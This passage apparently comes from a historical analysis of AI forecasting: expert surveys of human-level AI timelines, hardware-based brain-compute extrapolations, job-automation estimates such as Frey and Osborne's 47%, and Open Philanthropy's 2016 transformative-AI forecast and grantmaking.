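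The means for the TOP100 group were much later than the medians, at 2034, 2072 and 2168. Respondents could name any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be only a few decades earlier than the median but thousands of years later. A few very late answers raise the mean but hardly move the median, which is the middle answer. The 22-year gap between the median of 2050 and the mean of 2072 adds up to about 640 years across the 29 respondents, so one answer of 2690 could account for all of it.

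The median better summarizes what a typical respondent believed, but the medians for the three questions may have come from three different people. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of the averages. This made little difference to the 50% date, for which only 7 people answered "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. Counting those 28 as later than any year would put the median at around the 60th percentile of the years people named, so the overall 90% date would probably be later than 2075.

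A more serious worry is that people who thought the questions were misguided may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI who spoke at the 2011 conference, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The invitation to the TOP100 group said that Bostrom would use the answers in his book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, and three answered. Two were from the TOP100 group and gave earlier dates than that group's medians. The third, from the PT-AI group, gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, but with 25 of the 28 still not answering, the check was weak evidence.

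Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Before giving dates, respondents selected the research approaches they thought might contribute most to HLMI, a question included partly to make them think about what it would require. Nearly 18% included "no method will ever contribute" in their answers, but only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date. Cognitive science was the most popular approach, at 48%, followed by artificial neural networks at 40% and large datasets at 36%. The approaches people chose had no clear relationship to their dates, which is further reason to suspect that they did not base the dates on a detailed picture of how HLMI would be built.

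The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% in the TOP100 group. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", with averages of 24% in the AGI group, 8% in the TOP100 group and 6% among the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and not to produce well-founded predictions, but they thought the answers were reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence early.

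### From brain estimates to dates

The main alternative to surveying experts was to predict when computers would match the human brain's computing power. Forecasters estimated how much computation the brain does, usually in FLOPS (basic arithmetic operations per second). They then found what that much computing cost at the time and extended the price trend until the cost fell within a chosen budget.

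Grace (2015) worked through this for AI Impacts. She put the price of computing at about $10⁻¹³ for one FLOPS for an hour and assumed that it would keep falling tenfold every four years. As a budget she used $100 an hour, the cost of a fairly expensive human worker. The number of years from 2015 until a brain's worth of computing costs that little is:

years = 4 × log₁₀(brain's FLOPS × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 100)

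For the brain, Grace used figures that others had published. Moravec's estimate converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's to about 10¹⁶. In 2008, after an FHI workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the hardware needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. Workshop participants found three levels most plausible: a network of cells that fire signals, that network plus the electrical behaviour of each cell, and both of these plus the cells' chemistry.

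| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing cells | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate moves the forecast date four years later, so a thousandfold error shifts it by only twelve years. Raising the estimate from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOPS, for example, moves the date from 2043 to 2055. Published estimates vary far more than a thousandfold. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸, a range that corresponds to 64 years.

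The date is also sensitive to the price trend. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the long-run rate. At that pace, a thousandfold change in the brain estimate moves the date by 30 to 48 years, and the estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOPS gives a date between 2045 and 2063 instead of 2027. Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier dates also depended on the trend they used. For 10¹⁸ FLOPS and a budget of $1 million, they got 2019 by extending the supercomputer trend and 2042 by extending the trend for ordinary computers.

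Forecasters also disagreed about the price at which human-like machines would be built. Moravec thought they would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Grace thought somebody would build one by the time it cost $1 million, a price the fast trend reaches twelve years before $1,000. By 2009, Moravec believed that prices were falling more slowly and expected the remaining gap to close in another 20 to 30 years.

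AI Impacts tried to narrow the range by measuring communication instead of arithmetic. The number of signals crossing the connections between brain cells each second is roughly the number of connections, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, multiplied by how often each cell fires, between 0.1 and 2 times a second. A supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), measures something similar. *Brain performance in TEPS* uses this comparison to estimate that hardware matching the brain on this measure cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, and that the cost would fall below $100 an hour in roughly seven to fourteen years. The range is much narrower because scientists can count connections more easily than they can define an operation in a brain. The estimate still depends on the assumption that a signal passing between two cells is equivalent to one step in the benchmark.

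In 2017, AI Impacts combined its brain and price estimates into a date range for the arrival of hardware matching the brain at human cost, from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. It gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

### What a hardware date can tell a planner

Even if a forecast correctly predicted when computers would match the brain's processing power, human-level AI could come earlier if programmers found methods more efficient than the brain's, or much later if the brain uses methods nobody understands. Grace pointed out that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". The absence of such a revolution in 2015 was therefore evidence that his estimate was too low or that hardware was not enough.

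Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could survive outdoors and build a home together. Some forecasters added years to allow for the difficulty of software, but he thought every such adjustment he had seen was a guess, and he put very little weight on hardware-based forecasts.

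A later objection is that running a trained system takes far less computing than training it. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played about five million games of Go during training. A budget that pays for an hour of one brain's worth of computing might therefore be far too small to train the system.

Grace did the calculation anyway because human-level AI seemed disproportionately likely to arrive around the time the hardware became available. Planners could take that as a reason to watch computing costs closely, but it did little to help them choose between 2027 and 2055.

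### Shared sources behind surveys and hardware trends

Muehlhauser found it "a bit interesting" that simple hardware extrapolations agreed so closely with expert opinion. A planner can usually be more confident in an answer when two methods with different weaknesses agree on it. But he warned that these two were not fully independent, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been widely known for years and might have strongly influenced the experts. For example, a researcher might have read that computers would match the brain in the 2020s, added twenty years for software, and answered 2045 in a survey. Comparing her answer with Moravec's date would not test either one, because hers would be his calculation plus a guess about software.

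The FHI surveys had closer links to earlier forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom had published their own forecast dates for brain-equivalent hardware before they polled the 2011 conference. Attendees there also received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom reported significant overlap between that audience and the one at AGI-09, so surveys at the two conferences drew on some of the same people.

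Almost any forecast for the first half of the century would also have agreed with one of Grace's hardware dates, which ran from about 2009 to 2055. The median 50% dates were 2040 for the AGI-09 group's Turing test forecast and between 2040 and 2050 in the two FHI surveys.

Muehlhauser suspected that habit also influenced the forecasts. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems implausible without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. From a chart of past predictions, he estimated by eye that the median forecast date had moved about one year later for each year that passed.

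### Why published predictions may lean early

Dates that people volunteer also tend to be too early as a sample of what people expect. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a surprising and worrying claim that publishers are likely to want, while someone who expects it in a century has less reason to write a book about AI at all. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expected it before 2050 would mention it, but those who expected it later might not, and a researcher collecting predictions from the books would then find only the early ones.

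The people who compile predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction of AI by 2029 but omitted Kapor's. It also included several predictions of 70 years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out the people who gave the other two answers. AI Impacts tried to correct such entries in its version of the collection.

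Surveys should suffer less from selection bias than voluntary statements do, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and don't need a striking opinion to do so. When AI Impacts (2015) compared surveys with voluntary statements by similar people, about half the surveys gave later median dates and the rest were roughly in line. For instance, the median among the AI researchers Kruel surveyed was 2062, 11 years later than in comparable published statements. The true gap may be larger, because AI Impacts would record a statement that AI will exist by 2060 as a prediction of 2060, even if the person expected it in 2030. This makes voluntary predictions look later than they are.

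A planner in 2015 therefore had more reason to move the dates from AGI conferences and popular books later than to do the same with 2050, the year by which the TOP100 group gave a 50% chance of human-level AI. Muehlhauser considered that group's survey the only one that had questioned mainly AI scientists, avoided enthusiasts for human-level AI and chosen its respondents by an objective criterion, but it had only 29 replies. He proposed repeating it every three to five years with the 300 most-cited researchers and a higher response rate. He also wanted a Delphi survey of people from FHI and MIRI, along with AI scientists who had given very different dates.

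## Forecasts of job automation, 2013–2017

Forecasts about jobs reached more policymakers than forecasts about human-level AI. The best known, by an economist and an engineer at Oxford, was *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. By November 2020 the study had more than 6,800 citations on Google Scholar, according to the research project Technequality.

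Frey and Osborne knew the Oxford work on human-level AI. They thanked Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Sandberg for suggestions and cited Armstrong and Sotala on how hard it is to predict technology. They also repeated the 1970 prediction that Minsky denied having made.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had mostly assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks that follow explicit rules. In 2004 two of them cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as very hard to program. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne therefore assumed that, with enough data, machines could do almost any task that did not involve three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. They then estimated how much each occupation depends on these.

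1. They started from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation involves. After merging some categories and dropping those with missing data, they had 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of US jobs.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.
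3. For every occupation they took nine O*NET ratings that relate to the bottlenecks. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high.
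4. They trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled occupations. It fits a smooth function that turns the nine ratings into a single score, *f*, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. The probability that an occupation is automatable is then 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%.
5. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and added up the jobs. Occupations with a probability above 70% held 47% of US employment, those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%.

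To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the group labelled occupations consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the model was learning to reproduce the group's opinions. It could correct a stray label that didn't fit the pattern, but if the whole group had misjudged what machines could do, the model would have spread the mistake across all 702 occupations.

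### Why 47% is not a dated forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". None of the five steps in their method produces that period. The group labelled occupations automatable by judging what state-of-the-art equipment could do, and the model estimated how likely each occupation was to belong with them. A probability of 90% therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that machines will do the job by some year. Katja Grace and colleagues, by contrast, later asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular jobs.

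Frey and Osborne also made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The number would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, none of which they modelled.

In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne suggested treating their probabilities of automation as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations going first. They expected a wave of automation in transport, office support and production, then a slowdown until engineers overcame bottlenecks in complex handling, creativity and social intelligence. They considered jobs that need these abilities unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. This was the closest they came to a checkable long-horizon forecast, but most of the attention went to the jobs at risk.

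### Counting tasks instead of occupations

The main challenge to the 47% figure came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), whose *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* was commissioned by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for its work on the future of employment. They argued that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different things. They also stated the forecast's time horizon more firmly than the original had, describing the 47% as jobs that computers could perform "within the next 10 to 20 years".

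Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported what they did at work. They assigned each American in the survey the Frey and Osborne probabilities that might apply to that person's occupation. The survey's job categories were broad, so most people matched several occupations, and an algorithm gave more weight to the more likely matches. They then estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, and used that relationship to calculate a new probability for each person. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or higher. The average for the 21 countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Other researchers had estimated 59% for Germany using the original occupation-level probabilities.

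Retail sales shows how assessing individual workers instead of whole occupations produces the gap. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a probability of 92%, so all of them count towards the 47%. But Arntz and colleagues regarded group work and face-to-face contact as hard to automate, and found that only 4% of retail salespeople did their jobs with neither. When each worker has a separate probability, someone who spends the day advising customers can fall below the 70% line. The count also depends heavily on the line itself. A salesperson whose probability drops from 92% to 65% is no longer counted, although the estimated risk has fallen by less than a third.

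The 9% figure also has weaknesses. A job can contain tasks that are hard to automate and still be at risk. Cashiers deal with customers face to face all day, yet self-service checkouts have replaced much of their work, because shops reorganised the task so that it no longer required conversation. Some of the drop from 47% may also be statistical, since a model of this kind tends to predict values less extreme than those it was fitted to, which leaves fewer people above a high threshold.

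Arntz and colleagues derived their 9% estimate from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and so indirectly from the same 70 labels. The two studies count jobs differently, but both rely on one group's view of what machines could do in 2013.

### McKinsey's range of dates

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published *A Future That Works*, a report with a model that did give dates. The report counted work activities, a smaller unit than jobs. It estimated that technology already demonstrated could automate about half of the activities people were paid to do, but fewer than 5% of occupations entirely.

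The model then put each activity through four stages. Researchers first have to develop the capability it requires, such as understanding speech or handling objects. Engineers then have to build that capability into a product that works in a particular industry. The product has to become as cheap as the workers it would replace, which happens earlier where wages are high. Finally, employers have to adopt it, and McKinsey based the speed of adoption on how quickly earlier technologies had spread. A delay at any stage pushes back the final date, so a capability can exist for many years before it affects employment.

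In McKinsey's central scenario, half of all work activities would be automated by about 2055, but the date could be 20 years earlier or later. For someone who started work at 20 in 2017, that range runs from age 38 to age 78, or from mid-career to well past retirement. McKinsey gave no probabilities for these dates, so a planner deciding how much to spend on retraining could not tell how likely the early end of the range was.

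### What the White House did with 9% and 47%

The Executive Office of the President released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December 2016, two months after the National Science and Technology Council's report. Its staff had the two conflicting estimates, but not yet McKinsey's, and put the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two at "9 to 47 percent". The two figures come from different ways of counting, though presenting them as a range makes them look like the ends of one uncertain estimate. For comparison, staff noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6% of US jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more.

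Staff put more weight on who would be affected. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the President's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. The accompanying chart labels the same three numbers as median probabilities, which are a different quantity. Staff also used Arntz and colleagues' finding that 44% of Americans without a high-school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree. The two studies' agreement is weak corroboration because they used probabilities from a common source and so were unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

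The Council also made its own estimate of how many of 3.7 million driving jobs self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially change. It judged the share for each type of job, putting it at 80% to 100% for heavy-truck drivers but only 30% to 40% for school-bus drivers, since somebody would still have to look after the children. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, though the Council warned that the change might take "years or decades".

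Very few of the recommendations depended on these numbers. Staff proposed more investment in AI, better education and training, and a stronger safety net, and wrote that most of these strategies "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". They suggested raising annual federal job-training funds from $3 billion to $18 billion to retrain another 2.5 million people a year. They based the $18 billion on Germany's spending as a share of its economy, not on a forecast of how many people would need retraining. They also wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, with up to 52 more weeks in states losing jobs quickly.

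The clearest exception was the Executive Office of the President's advice that unemployment insurance might need a significant upgrade if the number of affected jobs approached Frey and Osborne's estimate. That estimate was a poor trigger because the 47% was the share of jobs that machines might be able to do, while unemployment insurance has to respond to people who have lost their jobs. The estimate could be correct even if automation put almost nobody out of work.

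Planners had two prominent estimates of job automation, which differed by a factor of five. They responded by choosing policies that made sense under either one, which was a reasonable way to handle the disagreement. A better forecast would therefore have changed the size of the plan but little else.

### How the job forecasts have held up

In 2022, the US technology-policy think tank ITIF checked Frey and Osborne's probabilities against employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Jobs for insurance underwriters, one of the occupations they had rated most at risk, grew by 16.4%. Jobs for recreational therapists, the occupation they had rated safest, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, ITIF found that higher risk scores went with weaker employment growth, but the correlation was only −0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth.

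ITIF said that Frey and Osborne's prediction that 47% of jobs would vanish had failed, but they had not predicted that. Eight years is also shorter than the "decade or two" in their forecast. They did say that the highest-scoring occupations would probably be automated first, so it is fair to test the order, which the scores predicted only slightly better than chance.

*Behind the headline number*, a review of the study's methods, tested whether the scores helped to explain changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. They added no explanatory power beyond economists' existing division of occupations into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The reviewers blamed the hand labels in particular, because the group had marked too many occupations as fully automatable. Results in Europe were slightly better. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*,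 a paper from the EU's vocational-training agency, found that occupations previously identified as fully automatable were more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink.

All of these checks use employment, which also changes with demand, trade and recessions. A machine may be able to do a job long before any employer buys one, so small job losses are weak evidence about whether Frey and Osborne were right about the technology. Fortune (2023) reported that they were asking whether they had underestimated the near-term effects, after a boom in generative AI that few people had foreseen a decade earlier.

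In 2025 Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft scored occupations by how well their work matched the tasks people were successfully doing with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Computer and mathematical work, office support and sales scored highest. Frey and Osborne had also rated most office support jobs as high risk, but they had placed science and engineering jobs, including mathematicians, among the safest because of the creativity involved.

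Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the two kinds of score with each other and with US employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. They were responding to a worry that the earlier forecasts had understated the range of occupations exposed to AI, which is almost the reverse of ITIF's worry. They could match 73 of the 80 occupations singled out by Tomlinson's team, according to Chicago Fed slides on the study. The period includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and shops for reasons unrelated to automation, and ends only two years after ChatGPT's release, so the data are better suited to finding where AI is useful than to measuring how many jobs it will replace.

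## How one funder planned around an uncertain forecast, 2014–2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, partly because of an estimate of how soon advanced AI might arrive, and it published its reasons at length. The White House, by contrast, chose policies that made sense whichever job forecast was right. Open Philanthropy's decision is the clearest case from the period of a long-range AI forecast affecting spending.

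### Interest in AI risk before the forecast

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. He first heard MIRI's arguments about the dangers of AI that year. He recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he assumed computer scientists had good counterarguments, since hardly any of them endorsed MIRI. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more AI researchers, he came to think that most had not engaged with the question.

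Karnofsky's staff began a short investigation in January 2014. Later that year, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Instead, the book won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, agreed that giving machines goals that match human values was a real problem. By early 2015, Karnofsky had decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so he could infer little from the experts' silence.

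The funder did not need a forecast date to support AI research. Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that it contributed $1,186,000 to a research programme that the Future of Life Institute launched in the first half of 2015. The published rationale, in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), was only that machines might match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century". During 2015, Karnofsky changed his mind about how soon to expect such systems. The forecast can therefore help explain why AI rose so high on the funder's list of priorities in 2016, but not why it was on the list.

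### What Muehlhauser's review concluded

Muehlhauser published his review of AI timelines in October 2015 to inform this work. He meant planners to adapt his definition of HLMI to their own concerns by adjusting settings such as the share of occupations and the limits on training time and cost. He suggested that someone worried about losing control of AI choose a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis, and ask when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker in each after a month of training, at any cost.

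He also pointed out that, under any definition of HLMI that covers most jobs, a machine will probably be far better than people at many of those jobs by the time it reaches human level at the last one. A planner who waits for HLMI could therefore miss much of the change.

Muehlhauser found most of the evidence weak. He thought surveys carried some information, because experts could all have said that HLMI was at least a century away, and they had not. He thought hardware extrapolations deserved very little weight. The remaining method was to list what current systems could not do and guess the minimum time researchers would need to fix it. For example, the most general game-playing system of 2015 could not yet beat the whole library of Atari 2600 games, so someone might guess that matching people at every PlayStation 3 game would take at least 15 more years. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone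 base such estimates on much more than gut feeling, but he used the method himself, and it was part of why he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years.

Any of these forecasts could also fail if the conditions behind it changed. Muehlhauser's list of possible disruptions included the end of Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip), social collapse, and a decision to hold back AI over safety fears. He also listed a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, which he thought might already have happened. Russell had estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

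Muehlhauser answered "Very little" to the question of what anyone knew about HLMI timelines. He gave a 70% interval of about 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135, and called even that unstable. The remaining 30% covers earlier and later dates. He was confident that HLMI would not arrive in ten years, so he probably put less than 15% before 2025 and more than 15% after 2135.

A funder cannot use an interval 110 years wide to decide when to act, but may only need to know whether the chance of an early arrival is large enough to matter. Karnofsky addressed that narrower question.

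### The definition of transformative AI

Karnofsky introduced the term transformative AI in his post of May 2016. Because it is a matter of judgement whether a change is as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. AI would count as transformative if it met any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
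- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or jobs that paid more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It was itself the main driver of such a change, for instance as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

He intended this definition to be easier to satisfy than HLMI in most respects. A system that greatly sped up one important science could be transformative even if it could not do most jobs. Having more ways to meet the definition makes an early date more likely. But the definition is stricter about cost. Muehlhauser's HLMI could cost 10,000 times as much as a worker, while a machine that qualified as transformative by doing most jobs would have to cost about as much as a worker.

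Open Philanthropy later found that the definition had also confused most readers, who imagined something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences and magazines. The funder meant a change that would affect human power and well-being more than the Black Death or the two world wars had. A forecaster might reasonably give that change a 10% chance and the smaller one a much higher chance, so readers who misunderstood the term would also have misjudged how bold the forecast was.

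### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would find at least a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036, and highly confident that it would find at least a 1% chance. He would have been somewhat surprised if years of further work had produced an estimate of 4%, but an estimate of 0.5% would have meant that he had badly misread the evidence.

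Both claims set a minimum, which makes them hard to score. Someone who put the chance at 10% and someone who put it at 60% could both have made the first claim. A minimum was enough for his purpose, since he only needed to know whether the chance was too large to ignore.

He started with the surveys and the hardware trends because he thought readers would expect them to matter most. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, both the median and the mean 10% dates fell within 20 years, and computers might already have matched the brain's processing power. But he distrusted the respondents' off-the-cuff answers. Those who simply projected past progress might have overlooked how fast the field was growing, which would make their dates too late. Companies had set up several large AI laboratories since 2010, and OpenAI's backers had just committed $1 billion. He also thought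 enthusiasm for the technology would make survey dates too early. He put much more weight on a different kind of evidence.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had a long series of conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early-career AI researchers and close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three more early-career researchers helped refine the list at a meeting in Open Philanthropy's offices.

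The list mattered because Karnofsky thought the date depended largely on whether AI needed many specialised insights or a few general ones. If reading papers, choosing questions and designing experiments each required its own kind of program, progress would be slow. If one method could learn all of them, progress on a few problems might bring machines to human level across many fields at once. He considered this an open question but thought deep learning, which trains large networks on data, had made such a general method more plausible. The same approach had recently produced large improvements in recognising images and speech and in playing Go. He thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI.

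He concluded from the advisers' work that the list of core problems was not clearly very long, that many of them might share solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. In that last respect AI looked different from growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several steps bound to be slow. He thought some problems might still prove very hard, such as unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. The combined views of the people working on the list implied at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

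Karnofsky's number therefore came mainly from the judgement of about six people. He used the surveys and hardware trends as a check, and wrote that he would have thought about the question quite differently if the 10% date in the surveys had been much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching the brain.

### The evidence readers could not check

The list of core problems was not public when Karnofsky posted, and he did not know whether it ever would be. He said his view rested on many undocumented conversations and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. He thought readers could reach the same view only by becoming experts or building similarly trusting relationships with experts. Karnofsky explained the structure of his argument much better than most of the forecasters Muehlhauser had criticised, but readers still could not see the step it most depended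 on.

Karnofsky also admitted that his advisers were not representative. They were young, worked on the cutting edge of machine learning and had come to him through a community that already took AI risk seriously. As with the attendees of AGI conferences, the way they were selected probably favoured early dates. In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned of an "echo chamber" and described an attempt to find critics. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, and 25 had agreed so far. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in private laboratories.

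The researchers who agreed to talk included fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few well-known researchers who he suspected were highly sceptical had declined. Most who did talk had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI. Their general approval is some evidence that the plan was not absurd, but little evidence of whether 10% was too high.

People also told him that a forecast this dramatic needed very strong support. He replied that two changes of comparable size had occurred in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. When people said that AI researchers had raised false alarms before, he answered that Muehlhauser had found only one clear wave of failed forecasts in his history. He was willing to discount the forecasts somewhat for researchers' enthusiasm, but not to an extreme degree.

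### The charge of acting on an arbitrary small probability

Karnofsky now had to explain how his own argument differed from Pascal's mugging, a kind of argument he had criticised MIRI's supporters for making. In the original thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward in return. However unlikely you think the stranger is to keep the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Some of MIRI's supporters had similarly argued that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity.

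He replied that he could have reached the opposite conclusion from his investigation. If the advisers had found more core problems, or more varied ones, or had given lower odds, he might have put the chance well below 10%. He also thought 10% was high enough for him to distinguish from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same for a new drug that was extremely effective against a broad range of cancers. Without the investigation, he said, these might have seemed about as likely as transformative AI.

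This is a good answer to the charge that he had made up a small number and multiplied it by enormous stakes. People routinely insure against risks comparable to a 10% chance. The comparisons with meat and cancer drugs also show that he did not give 10% to every exciting technology, but not that the 10% was accurate. Most of the findings that could have changed his mind would have come from the same few advisers.

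One of his supporting arguments is weaker. He wrote that a figure below 10% "would have no solid justification I can identify", but he had also written that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood at all, which applies equally to figures above 10%. The lack of an argument for a lower number supports 10% only if 10% is already the default, and the case for that default came from the advisers.

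Later criticism came from the opposite direction. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* asks whether, before ChatGPT, anyone who expected AI sooner than a median of 30 years away had any power over large amounts of the funder's money. The 2016 forecast does not answer this, because a 10% chance by 2036 is compatible with many different 50% dates. Karnofsky later gave about a 50% chance by 2060, in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*

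### What the forecast changed

In the second post, Karnofsky explained why he had chosen a 20-year window. Philanthropists often support people and institutions for a long time before seeing results, so an event 20 years away can already be urgent for a funder. He would therefore have given AI risk a lower priority if the chance within that window had been negligible.

The forecast also changed his view of whether early research could help. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early safety work would be useless. That argument is much weaker if the technology might be only 20 years away and might grow out of deep learning. Conversations about specific technical problems had also persuaded him that some of the work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,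 published in June 2016 by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five such problems. Open Philanthropy recommended it as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund, and disclosed that four of the writers were its friends and technical advisers, so the forecast and the research agenda came from overlapping groups of people.

Karnofsky called AI the funder's largest "bet" of the year, meaning its largest commitment of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. The spending figures in his *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* show how much the size of the bet depends on whether it is measured in staff time or money.

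| Cause | Approximate grants recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemics | $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $15 million |
| Risks from advanced AI | $11 million |

The funder gave more than $100 million in total, and AI received less than any of its other three main causes. Karnofsky had warned that few organisations were ready to take the money, so the forecast could raise AI's priority without raising its budget as quickly.

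Half of the AI money went to one grant of $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records that detailed talks about a centre began after the decision to make AI a major priority. The stated aim was to help establish AI safety as an academic field, which would be useful on almost any timeline. Staff also recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's advisers, a forecast they could learn from much sooner than the one for 2036.

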